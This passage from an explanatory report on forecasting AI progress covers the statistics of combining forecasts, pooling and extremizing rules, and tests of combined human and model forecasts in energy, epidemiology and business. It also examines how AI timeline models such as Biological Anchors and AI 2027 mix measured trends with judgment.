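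The shape of the curve thus depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and very different learners can produce the same shape. Novikov concludes that we can't infer how a learner works from its learning curve. Sahal's result shows that cost can follow a power law even if nobody learns from production. The learning model treats each situation as either mastered or not, so it can't represent how a learner uses what it learned in some situations to handle new ones. This ability, called generalization, is central to modern AI.

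The similarity between experience curves and scaling laws gives forecasters a reason to watch for the same problems in both, such as floors that early data don't show. But it doesn't justify transferring a learning rate or an error record from one to the other. An industry's cumulative output grows only once, while a laboratory can train models of many sizes from scratch and change one factor at a time. The errors that Farmer and Lafond measured on 53 technologies include the effects of wars, shortages and changes in demand, none of which affect how well a scaling law fits a set of controlled training runs.

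## The statistics of combining forecasts

When methods give different forecasts, a forecaster can pick the one that seems best or combine them. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), J. M. Bates and Clive Granger argued for combining them. They said that the rejected forecast nearly always contains some useful information, because it uses data that the other ignores or makes a different assumption about how the variables are related. When they combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, the combination had a lower mean squared error than either set.

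### The error of a weighted average

Suppose a judge and a trend forecast the same quantity. A forecaster gives the judge a weight of w and the trend a weight of 1 − w. Because the weights add up to one, the error of the combination is the weighted average of the two errors:

e = w × e₁ + (1 − w) × e₂

Assume that both forecasts are unbiased, so their errors average zero in the long run. Squaring the equation and averaging over many forecasts gives the error variance:

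variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the two errors. ρ is the error correlation, which is positive if the forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. Plotted against w, the variance is a U-shaped curve, and Bates and Granger's optimal weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

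If two forecasts are equally accurate, the best weight on each is one half, and the variance of the combined error is σ²(1 + ρ)/2, where σ² is the error variance of each forecast and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0, averaging halves the variance and reduces the typical error by 29%. With a correlation of 0.8, it reduces the variance by only 10% and the typical error by 5%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.8, averaging even an unlimited number of equally accurate forecasts reduces the variance by only 20%. Averaging Wright's law with a Moore-type trend gains little because their forecasts usually miss in the same direction.

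Now suppose the judge's typical error is 0.2 OOM and the trend's is 0.4. If the errors are uncorrelated, the judge should get 80% of the weight, and the combination's typical error is 0.18 OOM. Equal weights give 0.22, which is worse than using the judge alone.

At a correlation of 0.5, the trend's best weight is zero, and at 0.8 it is −33%. With a weight of −33%, if the judge says 10 hours and the trend says 40, the formula gives 6.3 hours (working in logarithms), which is lower than either forecast. The two forecasts probably share an error, and the trend's error is usually larger, so a trend far above the judge suggests that the judge is too high as well. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that a weight becomes negative when the correlation exceeds the smaller typical error divided by the larger one, which is 0.5 here.

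Averaging can't remove a shared bias. Suppose two forecasts are both 0.3 OOM (a factor of two) too low on average and also have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM. The mean squared error of each is 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. Averaging the forecasts halves the random part and lowers the total to 0.135. Averaging a thousand such forecasts would still leave 0.09, almost all of it from the bias.

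A forecaster who knows the bias can correct for it by moving the forecast up. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025) lists this kind of statistical correction among the standard ways to use human judgment. But the forecaster has to estimate the bias from past errors. With four independent questions and random errors of 0.3 OOM, the estimate has a standard error of 0.15 OOM. The bias may also shrink once people notice it, and the correction would then push forecasts too high.

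### Bracketing

Suppose again that the judge's forecast is 10 hours and the trend's is 40. If the outcome is 20 hours, the errors are 10 and 20 hours, so picking one forecast at random gives an average error of 15 hours. The mean of the forecasts, 25 hours, is off by only 5. If the outcome is 60 hours, the errors are 50 and 20 hours. A random pick then has an average error of 35 hours, and the mean is also off by 35.

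In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll call it bracketing when forecasts fall on either side of the outcome. In their experiments, many people wrongly believed that the average of two estimates is never more accurate than a typical single estimate.

When two forecasts differ, the squared error of their average is always lower than the mean squared error of picking one at random. The difference is a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts, which is 225 here. A random pick has a mean squared error of 250 if the outcome is 20 hours and 1,450 if it is 60, so averaging removes 90% of the error in the first case and 16% in the second. If the outcome is 60 hours, the trend alone would be much more accurate than the average.

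Bracketing becomes less common as errors become more alike. With normally distributed errors, two unbiased forecasts bracket the outcome half the time if their errors are independent, but only about a fifth of the time if the correlation is 0.8. A shared bias as large as the typical random error reduces the rate for independent errors from 50% to 27%. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) say in *Forecast combinations* that bracketing is rare in practice because forecasters usually rely on overlapping data and similar methods.

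People may also choose their advisers badly. Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes an experiment in which participants rated groups of business consultants. Those who saw only the consultants' fields preferred diverse groups, while those who saw only the forecasts trusted consultants who agreed with one another. A forecaster who looks for agreement may therefore reject the forecasts that would make averaging most useful.

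### Why equal weights are hard to beat

If forecasters knew the true error sizes and correlation, the optimal weights could never do worse than equal weights. In practice they estimate the weights from past errors, and equal weights often do better. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes it to errors in the estimated weights.

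Suppose two forecasts have typical errors of 0.30 and 0.35 orders of magnitude and a correlation of 0.5. The more accurate one should get 65% of the weight, so equal weights are 15 percentage points off. A weight estimated from ten past questions has a standard error of about 27 points. Equal weights raise the error variance 3% above the minimum, while weights estimated from ten questions raise it by about 10% on average. Estimated weights become better than equal weights only when there are more than about 31 past questions to estimate them from.

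*Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) gives a general rule that, even in ideal conditions, estimating weights for m forecasts from T past outcomes raises the mean squared error by about (m − 1)/T, or 6% with seven forecasts and 100 past outcomes. In the paper's simulations of equally accurate forecasters with positively correlated errors, the optimal weights usually improved on the simple average by less than 5%, so a 6% increase in error would outweigh nearly all the possible gains. The paper also studies 6,648 groups of three professional forecasters of US economic growth. On new data, the simple average beat estimated weights in about half the groups.

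Estimation error is one reason a simple average can beat estimated weights. Another is that the best weights can change when the process being forecast changes, as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) points out. In AI, the arrival of reasoning models may have been such a change. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), Frazier, Covey and colleagues argue that the usual tests often lack the statistical power to detect better weights, which favors the simple average. They find that more efficient ways of estimating the weights, when feasible, can avoid this problem.

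Some methods compromise between equal and fully estimated weights. Smith and Wallis support ignoring the correlation and making each weight inversely proportional to the forecast's mean squared error, which gives 58% and 42% in the example. Another method is to drop the worst forecasters and average the rest equally. Soll and two colleagues found that the average forecast of the ten economists with the best recent records was more accurate than the average forecast of everyone in a survey.

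The record of AI forecasts is too short for most methods of estimating weights. By mid-2025, only four of the Persuasion Tournament's questions about AI capabilities had been resolved. For two forecasts and four outcomes, Elliott and Liao's rule puts the loss from estimating weights at 25%, and the true loss is probably higher because the four outcomes were related. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default for AI forecasts, unless there is a strong reason to trust one method more.

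A forecaster still has to decide what to count as one forecast. Clemen and Winkler (1986) note that equal weights treat the forecasts as interchangeable. If nine analysts extend the same METR graph and one panel gives its own judgment, a simple average gives the graph 90% of the weight. Averaging the nine analysts' forecasts first, then combining the result with the panel's, avoids this.

### Pooling rules for a judge and a trend

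The method of averaging matters too. Suppose the judge's median for a time horizon is 10 hours, with an 80% range of 5 to 20, and the trend's median is 40 hours, with an 80% range of 20 to 80. Assume both forecasts are normal curves on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Median | 80% range | Chance of more than 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 10 hours | 5 to 20 | 0.5% |
| Trend | 40 hours | 20 to 80 | 50% |
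| Arithmetic mean of quantiles | 25 hours | 12.5 to 50 | 19% |
| Geometric mean of quantiles | 20 hours | 10 to 40 | 10% |
| Average of probabilities | 20 hours | 6.3 to 63 | 25% |

The geometric mean is the square root of 10 × 40, which is 20. It is one doubling above the judge's forecast and one below the trend's, so it suits quantities that grow exponentially. It also gives equivalent answers for a ratio and its inverse. If two forecasts of a price are $10 and $40 per unit, their geometric mean is $20 per unit, whether it is calculated from the prices or from their inverses, 0.1 and 0.025 units per dollar. The arithmetic mean is $25 per unit when calculated from the prices, but $16 when calculated from the inverses.

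To average quantiles, a forecaster averages the two 10th percentiles, then the two medians, and so on through the distribution. Here, this produces a single curve centered between the two forecasts. To average probabilities, the forecaster averages the probabilities from the judge and the trend for each possible outcome. On a logarithmic scale, the curve this produces has two peaks, near 10 and 40 hours, and its median of 20 hours is in the dip between them.

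Two peaks in the combined forecast make sense if the individual forecasts represent rival theories. The trend may continue, or the obstacle the judge expects may stop it, and an outcome halfway between could be less likely than either. One peak in the middle makes more sense if the judge's forecast and the trend are imprecise estimates of the same thing.

*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated forecasts makes the combined forecast's range too wide. Averaging quantiles gives a narrower range, but researchers disagree about which rule is better. The paper recommends testing both rules on the problem at hand and proposes a method between the two.

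The medians are so far apart that at least one of the two ranges in the table is probably too narrow. If both ranges were well calibrated, the medians would be at least this far apart only about 7% of the time with independent errors, and almost never with an error correlation of 0.8. The likelihood that a range is too narrow is an argument for averaging probabilities, which gives a wider range.

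*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that no pooling rule has every desirable property. When forecasters average probabilities, the pooled chance of an event depends only on the chances they gave that event. Logarithmic pooling, which averages the log odds for a yes-or-no question, lacks this property. It gives a 7% chance of more than 40 hours if the forecasters pool only their probabilities of that event, but 10% if they pool their whole curves. The advantage of logarithmic pooling is that when everyone learns the same new fact, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after.

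### When to push a pooled probability away from 50%

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) describes a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair coin to land heads, so the odds that the drawn coin is two-headed rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3.

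If two forecasters saw the same coin flip and both say 2/3, the best combined forecast is 2/3. If they saw separate flips that both landed heads, each still says 2/3, but the combined odds are 4:1, so the best combined forecast is 4/5. Any average of their forecasts is still 2/3. The forecasts alone don't show which case applies, so whoever combines them has to know where the evidence came from.

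Extremizing means moving an average forecast further from 50% to allow for separate evidence. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) explains that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremizing, while forecasts from very different sources need a lot. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* compared methods of combining forecasts on 899 resolved Metaculus questions and found that one extremizing formula beat most of the others.

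According to *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, combining forecasts should start from the base rate, which is how often such events usually happen. Suppose the base rate is 10%, and two forecasters with separate evidence each say 20%. Each forecaster's evidence has raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Applying that factor twice, once for each forecaster, gives a best forecast of 36%, which is further from the base rate than 20% is but closer to 50%.

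Extremizing can also make a forecast less accurate if the forecasters share evidence or are overconfident. The Persuasion Tournament's two groups gave AI, on average, only about a 5% chance of winning Olympiad gold by July 2025. Pushing that average further from 50% would have increased its error.

### Four ways to combine a trend with judgment

The simplest way to combine the two forecasts is to make them separately and average the results. Anyone can later score each forecast, measure the correlation between their errors and change the weights. But the average doesn't show why the forecasts differ, and it may hide incompatible assumptions.

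Judges can instead start from the trend and adjust it. If the trend forecast is 40 hours and a judge knows that a major developer has delayed its next model, the judge might lower the forecast to 30. *Forecasting* (2020) reports that such adjustment is the most common use of judgment in business forecasting. It works best when people know something specific that the past data don't include. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) warns that people can overreact, introduce bias or leave no record of their changes. Its method uses language models to propose adjustments backed by evidence. Recording the forecast before and after adjustment lets analysts check whether the judge improved it.

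People can also supply inputs to a model, as when Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into a compute-based model of AI timelines. The judges can then concentrate on questions they know something about, while the model does the arithmetic. But a small difference in an estimated growth rate compounds into a large difference in the forecast over several years.

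In a Bayesian forecast, the forecaster starts with the trend as the prior and updates it on new evidence. Suppose the trend gives a 50% chance that the horizon will exceed 40 hours. A developer then announces a delay, and the forecaster considers this news twice as likely if the horizon will stay below 40 hours as if it will exceed 40. The odds of exceeding 40 hours fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and the probability falls from 50% to 33%. Unlike an ordinary adjustment, this method requires the forecaster to state how strong the evidence is, so others can challenge the number.

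A forecaster can treat the judge's forecast as evidence in the same way. If the trend in the table is the prior and the errors are independent, the updated median is 20 hours and the 80% range is 12 to 33 hours. The median is the same as the geometric mean, but the range is narrower than with any of the pooling rules. If the error correlation is 0.8, the range should be about 10 to 39 hours.

### Double counting

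All four methods can count the same evidence twice if the experts have already seen the trend. Suppose the trend and an expert's own evidence are equally reliable and have independent errors, and the expert has given them equal weight on a logarithmic scale. If the trend gives 40 hours and the expert forecasts 10, the expert's own evidence must have pointed to 2.5 hours. Averaging the expert's forecast with the trend on the same scale gives 20 hours, which in effect gives the trend 75% of the weight.

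The best forecast in this case is the judge's original 10 hours. Averaging in the trend again makes the error variance 25% larger. Bates and Granger's formula would give the trend a weight of zero, but only if the forecaster knew the errors' correlation was 0.71. A forecaster who assumed the errors were independent would give the trend too much weight and make the range too narrow.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by asking experts for a judgment before showing them the trend, or by asking only what they know that the trend leaves out. But when Soll and two colleagues asked people to choose a question to get a second opinion on a building's height, 40% chose one that revealed their own estimate. Many AI experts will have seen METR's graph long before anyone asks them for a forecast, so the best remaining option may be to ask how much weight they gave it.

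Experts may also have seen a trend and given it too little weight, in which case including it again can improve the forecast. Many of the tournament's superforecasters considered the trend in training costs and rejected it. Costs then grew even faster than Epoch AI's trend at the time, so averaging the superforecasters' rate with that trend would have reduced their error.

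## Tests of combined forecasts outside AI

Energy researchers, epidemiologists, companies and intelligence agencies have compared human forecasts with statistical ones or combined the two. Whether their results apply to AI depends on how many separate outcomes they cover, how soon the forecasters learned about their errors, and whether they knew anything that the models left out.

### Experts against cost models in energy

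The most relevant comparison is *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, in which Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested expert elicitations and four statistical models of energy technology costs against the costs observed in 2019. They made the model forecasts from various past years. The models related cost either to cumulative deployment, as Wright's law does, or to time. The six technologies with enough data were nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyzer, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*

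The models' 90% ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. Some models' ranges contained it more often than others. For 2030 costs, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, even though the experts' earlier ranges had missed more often.

Both approaches underestimated progress. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the median forecasts were above the observed cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by new policies and by social and market forces. Neither the past cost data nor the experts' forecasts fully reflected this change.

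The six technologies provide fewer than six independent tests, because two are kinds of wind power, two are kinds of electrolyzer, and all the forecasts ended in the same year. The experts also made their forecasts before the outcomes were known, while the researchers produced the model forecasts later, when they could know which rules had worked. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are better for most technologies.

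Averaging the experts' forecasts with the models' could have reduced the experts' overconfidence, depending on the pooling rule, but it could not have removed the error they shared. Suppose a technology ends up costing $1.00 and both forecasts are normal distributions on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Median | 90% range | Contains $1.00? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $1.80 | $1.50 to $2.16 | No |
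| Model | $1.40 | $0.80 to $2.45 | Yes |
| Geometric mean of quantiles | $1.59 | $1.10 to $2.30 | No |
| Average of probabilities | $1.69 | $0.91 to $2.26 | Yes |

In this made-up case, averaging probabilities produces a range that contains the outcome, but its median is farther from the outcome than the model's. Lafond and colleagues found that the errors of models of this kind are highly correlated, so adding more of them would not help much.

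Similarly, superforecasters and Epoch AI both underestimated the growth of AI training costs. The energy result is therefore a useful warning about shared bias, but it is a weak basis for choosing weights because it covers few technologies over at most ten years, and the experts could see the same cost data as the models.

### Wind experts before and after a large miss

Two surveys of wind experts show how people revise their forecasts after large errors. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* reports the 2015 survey of 163 experts. Their median forecasts were that the cost of wind power would fall by 24% to 30% by 2030 and by 35% to 41% by 2050, depending on the type.

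Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) report in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* that the cost of onshore wind fell by 28% to 36% between 2014 and 2019, and the cost of offshore wind by 28% to 49%. Both declines were much larger than the experts had expected by 2019, even in a scenario that they gave only a 10% chance of being exceeded.

A learning curve would have done no better than the experts for onshore wind. The actual fall in cost implies a learning rate of 35% to 46%, two to four times the long-term rate. Those figures also imply that cumulative capacity grew by about three-quarters of a doubling. A forecaster who knew this and assumed a learning rate of 15% would have predicted a fall of 11%. Averaging that forecast with the experts' would have left most of the error.

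Expert judgment looks better for offshore wind. Some studies found that its cost had risen between 2000 and 2014, so an extrapolation would probably have shown further increases. The experts correctly expected costs to fall, though they underestimated how fast. An average of the two forecasts would have been less accurate than the experts' forecast alone.

Wiser and colleagues examined several causes of the miss. The survey instructions were to ignore interest rates and the price of materials such as steel. Both fell, but allowing for them closed only a small part of the gap for onshore wind. Governments also began to buy wind power through auctions, which put downward pressure on prices. Turbines grew faster than expected, too. By 2019, 31% of the way from 2014 to 2030, their capacity had risen by 44% to 48% of the increase that the experts had forecast for the whole period.

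The more accurate experts were more optimistic about costs and left a wider gap between their median and low-cost forecasts. For onshore wind, they tended to have broad knowledge of the market or technology instead of specializing in one component. The type of organization they worked for made no difference.

In 2020, Wiser and colleagues surveyed 140 experts with similar questions. The earlier survey had supplied a default figure for current costs, which may have anchored people's answers, so this time respondents had to estimate current costs first. The new cost forecasts for 2050 were about 50% lower than the old ones, but the implied yearly rates of decline show that most of the correction was to the starting cost.

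| Period | Total fall in cost | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in 2015, for 2014 to 2050 | 35% to 41% | 1.2% to 1.5% |
| Actual onshore cost, 2014 to 2019 | 28% to 36% | 6.4% to 8.5% |
| Forecast in 2020, for 2019 to 2050 | 37% to 49% | 1.5% to 2.1% |

The experts may have been right to expect a slowdown, because five years of rapidly falling costs are weak evidence about the next thirty. But to avoid repeating their error, they would have to revise how fast they expect costs to fall, not just accept the latest cost.

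The distinction matters more in AI because growth is much faster. Suppose a forecaster expects time horizons to double every seven months, but they double every 3.6 months. Even if the forecaster starts from the correct current value each year, each one-year forecast will be too low by a factor of about three. The wind surveys were five years apart, whereas the LEAP panel answers questions every month and sees some outcomes within a year, so the wind surveys don't show whether AI experts would adjust their expected growth rates sooner.

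Fear of ridicule may slow such corrections. Gambhir, a researcher who studies cost forecasts, told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80% in ten years, even though solar power's costs have fallen that fast. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that recent studies still find many projections too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

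### Improving the experts' part of a forecast

In 2021, Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan proposed a way to reduce experts' overconfidence before combining their forecasts with a model's. Specialists in the technology estimate its future cost or performance, while specialists in adoption and public policy consider conditions outside the laboratory that could change those estimates, such as a subsidy, a trade barrier or public opposition. The procedure repeatedly brings the two sets of judgments together so that the technical forecast can account for these conditions.

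For wind power in 2015, technical experts might have forecast turbine sizes and construction costs. A policy specialist could then have asked what would happen if governments replaced fixed payments with auctions. The technical experts would have had to estimate how far competition could lower prices, and might have widened their forecast range.

The evidence comes from a pilot study of one part of this procedure. Forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. That is probably an improvement, because experts' ranges are usually too narrow, and the wind experts who left more room for low costs were more accurate. But the pilot did not measure accuracy. To show that the briefings help, researchers would have to wait for the outcomes and check that the extra coverage was worth the loss of precision.

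How experts give their forecasts also affects how wide their ranges are. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* combined data from 16 elicitations, in which 169 experts forecast the 2030 costs of five energy technologies. Experts gave wider ranges in person than by mail or online, and academics gave wider ranges than people in government or industry. Interviewing thousands of AI researchers in person would be impractical, but interviewing a small panel would be feasible.

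Forecasters can also ask experts about a technology's traits, which they can judge more reliably than its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024 for technologies with little cost history. Experts rate how complex each component is and how much it must be customized for each site. The researchers then forecast costs using the learning rates of past technologies with similar traits. A standardized product such as a solar panel would get a higher learning rate than a plant that engineers redesign for every site.

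Sievert and colleagues tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. The forecast cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. However, a range can overlap heavily with actual costs because it is wide rather than precise. The cost histories of solar and wind were also already well known when the researchers chose the method.

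This division of labor could suit AI forecasting, because experts know things about particular tasks that a general capability trend doesn't capture. Experts might rate how easily a computer can check the answers or how much the work depends on other people, and forecasters could then apply the rates of progress seen on similar tasks. METR's data on different fields and on the "messiness" of tasks would be a starting point, but they cover only a few years and mostly software.

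### Crowds and disease models

Epidemiologists have tested combined forecasts on questions whose answers are known within weeks. From January to June 2021, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (*Chimeric forecasting*, 2022) asked people on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open to forecast weekly COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States two or three weeks ahead. They combined these forecasts with those of computational models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected the work of more than 80 modeling teams. They used the same deadline for people and models to keep the comparison fair.

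They scored the forecasts with a measure that rewards narrow ranges but penalizes misses. For an 80% range, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. Suppose the outcome is 420,000 cases. A range of 300,000 to 400,000 scores 100,000 for its width and 200,000 for the miss, a total of 300,000. A range of 250,000 to 450,000 scores 200,000, because it contains the outcome. The study's full score averages the results for several such ranges and the error of the median.

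Adding human forecasts to the models improved forecasts of cases but made little difference to forecasts of deaths. McAndrew and colleagues mention a similar pattern in Germany and Poland, where a crowd improved the combined forecasts of cases but perhaps not of deaths. Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so the models' inputs may already have contained most of the useful information about deaths. With only six forecasts of each quantity, the study is too small to estimate the gain reliably, and McAndrew and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses.

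Human judgment was not always this useful in the pandemic. CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's* describes a survey in which 164 British experts gave ranges that they were 75% sure would contain the outcome. Only 44% of the experts' ranges did, and only 12% of the public's. A combined forecast that gave such ranges a lot of weight could easily have been overconfident.

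The COVID-19 forecasters learned how accurate they were within a month, and they could use news about vaccines, variants and local restrictions that had not yet affected the case counts. Some AI questions are comparable, such as a company's revenue next quarter or the score of a model due next month, but forecasts of AI in 2035 are much less comparable. Over ten years, the advantage people get from knowing recent news will probably fade, while errors in the assumed growth rate will accumulate.

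### Managers and company models

Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch reported the best-known business test in 1990. They studied five forecasting problems in which companies predicted either sales of fashion items or how many customers would redeem a coupon. For each problem, they compared the forecasts of a statistical model, the managers' forecasts and a combination of the two. They treated the part of each manager's forecast that the model's data could not explain as the manager's intuition.

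The combination beat both the model and the managers in all five cases. On average it raised R², the share of variation that a forecast explains, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two. These figures imply that R² rose from roughly 0.56 to 0.65, which cuts the unexplained variation by about a fifth. Averaging two equally accurate, unbiased forecasts would give the same gain if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. Blattberg and Hoch proposed a simple rule of weighting the model and the manager equally.

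They attributed the result to the different strengths of people and models. A model applies the same weights every time, while a buyer may notice that a color has gone out of fashion. Companies also make many similar forecasts each season and soon see the sales figures, so managers can learn which hunches work.

AI forecasters seldom have these advantages. A company may sell hundreds of garments in one season, but there is only one frontier of AI capability, and a surprise there affects many questions at once. R² can also hide the persistent underestimation of benchmark progress, the error that has mattered most in AI forecasting. If R² is calculated as a squared correlation, forecasts that are always exactly half the true value get a perfect score. A gain in R² is therefore no evidence that combining forecasts would have removed this underestimation.

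Companies more often let people adjust a model's forecast than take the average of two separate forecasts. Robert Fildes and three colleagues studied this practice in 2009, using more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. A computer produced each initial forecast, and the company's planners could then adjust it for events such as a promotion. The researchers compared the initial and final forecasts with actual demand.

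Adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. This may be because planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as the loss of a major customer, and small ones when they are reacting to noise. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

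A company with thousands of records can correct such habits. If upward adjustments are usually twice as large as they should be, the company can halve them, which is the same as averaging the adjusted forecast with the original. For example, if the computer predicts sales of 100 and a planner raises this to 140, the corrected forecast is 120.

AI forecasters should not copy the planners' correction of halving upward adjustments. The planners were too optimistic about sales, but people's forecasts of AI benchmarks have mostly been too low, so halving an upward adjustment could make the error worse. AI forecasters can still record the trend forecast, the adjustment and the reason for it, though they would need many such records to tell a consistent bias from bad luck. Before then, they could require anyone who changes the trend forecast to name a specific reason, such as a delayed chip or a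 new training method.

### The IARPA hybrid competition

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched its Hybrid Forecasting Competition in 2017 to test whether people and machines could forecast world events better together. One entry, SAGE, showed some users forecasts from statistical models, which they could accept, adjust or ignore. SAGE then combined the human and machine forecasts, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and corrected for overconfidence.

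In 2023, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues published results from a hybrid system that combined human and machine forecasts. Over eight months, 1,085 users forecast 398 questions. The hybrid system was more accurate than a comparison group that had no machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine forecasts also did better than those who saw only historical data, and including the machine forecasts directly in the final combination improved its accuracy further.

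The main comparison was with people working without machine forecasts, so it measured what models add to human judgment, whereas the COVID-19 study measured what people add to models. A hybrid can beat people alone just because the model is more accurate than they are, and the model alone might then do as well as the hybrid. A full test of combined forecasts of AI progress would score the trend, the human forecasts and the combination on the same questions.

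Of all these studies, the competition most resembles the AI questions on forecasting sites. It had many forecasters and hundreds of questions about varied events, which were resolved within months. But its questions came from many parts of world affairs, so a single surprise was unlikely to make most of the forecasts wrong. Questions about AI benchmarks, revenue and chip sales often depend on the same few companies, so 400 of them would provide much less independent evidence than 400 questions like the competition's.

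SAGE's designers could decide who saw the machine forecasts and who saw only the data, which let them measure the effect of the forecasts themselves. This is hard to reproduce in AI because many experts on a new panel would already know METR's trend. Researchers could still show a randomly chosen group of them an unpublished forecast, such as a new model's expected score on a private test, and compare that group's accuracy with that of the others.

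## AI timeline models that mix trends and judgment

Several models, including Epoch AI's Direct Approach, forecast when AI will reach a given level of ability, using measured trends where they exist and people's judgment for everything else. Most of the events they forecast have not happened, so researchers cannot score the models as they scored the energy and COVID-19 forecasts. But anyone can change one input at a time and see how much the forecast date changes.

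### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report used the human brain to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarizes the method, Cotra estimated how much computation the brain does, then how much compute it would take to train a neural network that does as much, and reduced this amount to allow for better algorithms. Cotra then used forecasts of hardware prices and spending to estimate the year when a developer could afford the training.

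Comparisons with biology give very different figures for the computation needed to train an AI system. By adulthood, a person's brain has done roughly 10²⁴ operations, while all the animals in our evolutionary history did about 10⁴¹. Cotra used judgment to weight several such "anchors", giving 5% to the lifetime figure, 10% to evolution, 10% to an estimate based on the size of the genome, and 65% in total to three estimates based on how neural networks learn. The last 10% allowed for the possibility that all these figures were too low.

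The other inputs started from trends. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until it reached 1% of US output. The median date was about 2052.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the premises impressively correct but the conclusion twenty years too late. Cotra's spending forecast for 2025 was close to the roughly $700 million that Epoch AI's trend implies, but the growth rates were too low. Cotra assumed about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year for hardware, where Epoch AI's recent figure is 0.17, about 0.15 for spending after 2025, where it is 0.54, and about 0.12 for algorithms, where it is 0.40.

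Cotra's inputs imply about nine orders of magnitude (OOM) of growth in effective compute between 2025 and 2052. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress, to 0.40 OOM a year, produces the same growth by about 2039. Changing all three inputs, but keeping the limit on spending, produces it by about 2036. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore explains most of the forecast's error. Cotra chose that rate by judgment, assuming about half the 0.23 OOM a year that OpenAI had measured for image recognition.

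A more accurate figure for one input would have corrected the forecast date only if the other inputs had stayed the same. Forecasters who feel pressure to publish a reasonable-sounding date can adjust one uncertain input to offset another, perhaps without noticing. In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040.

### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail in *AI 2027* how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. In an AXRP interview (*50*, 2026), their co-author Eli Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

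*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its methods extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon until it is long enough for such a system. The table gives 80% ranges.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in March 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes | Measurement |
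| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgment between measured trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | Lifland: 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years); Jurkovic: 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgment |
| Shape of growth | Lifland: 45% steady doubling, 45% faster and faster, 10% slower and slower | Judgment |
| Time to make the system fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Price trends, adjusted by judgment |
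| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Judgment |

If growth speeds up, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Going from 15 minutes to 1.5 working months takes 10 doublings, and reaching 10 working years takes 16.3. The next table gives the resulting dates, leaving out the last two inputs and any help from AI in research.

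| Shape of growth | Horizon reaches 10 years | Horizon reaches 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | April 2028 | August 2027 |
| Steady doubling | April 2031 | December 2028 |
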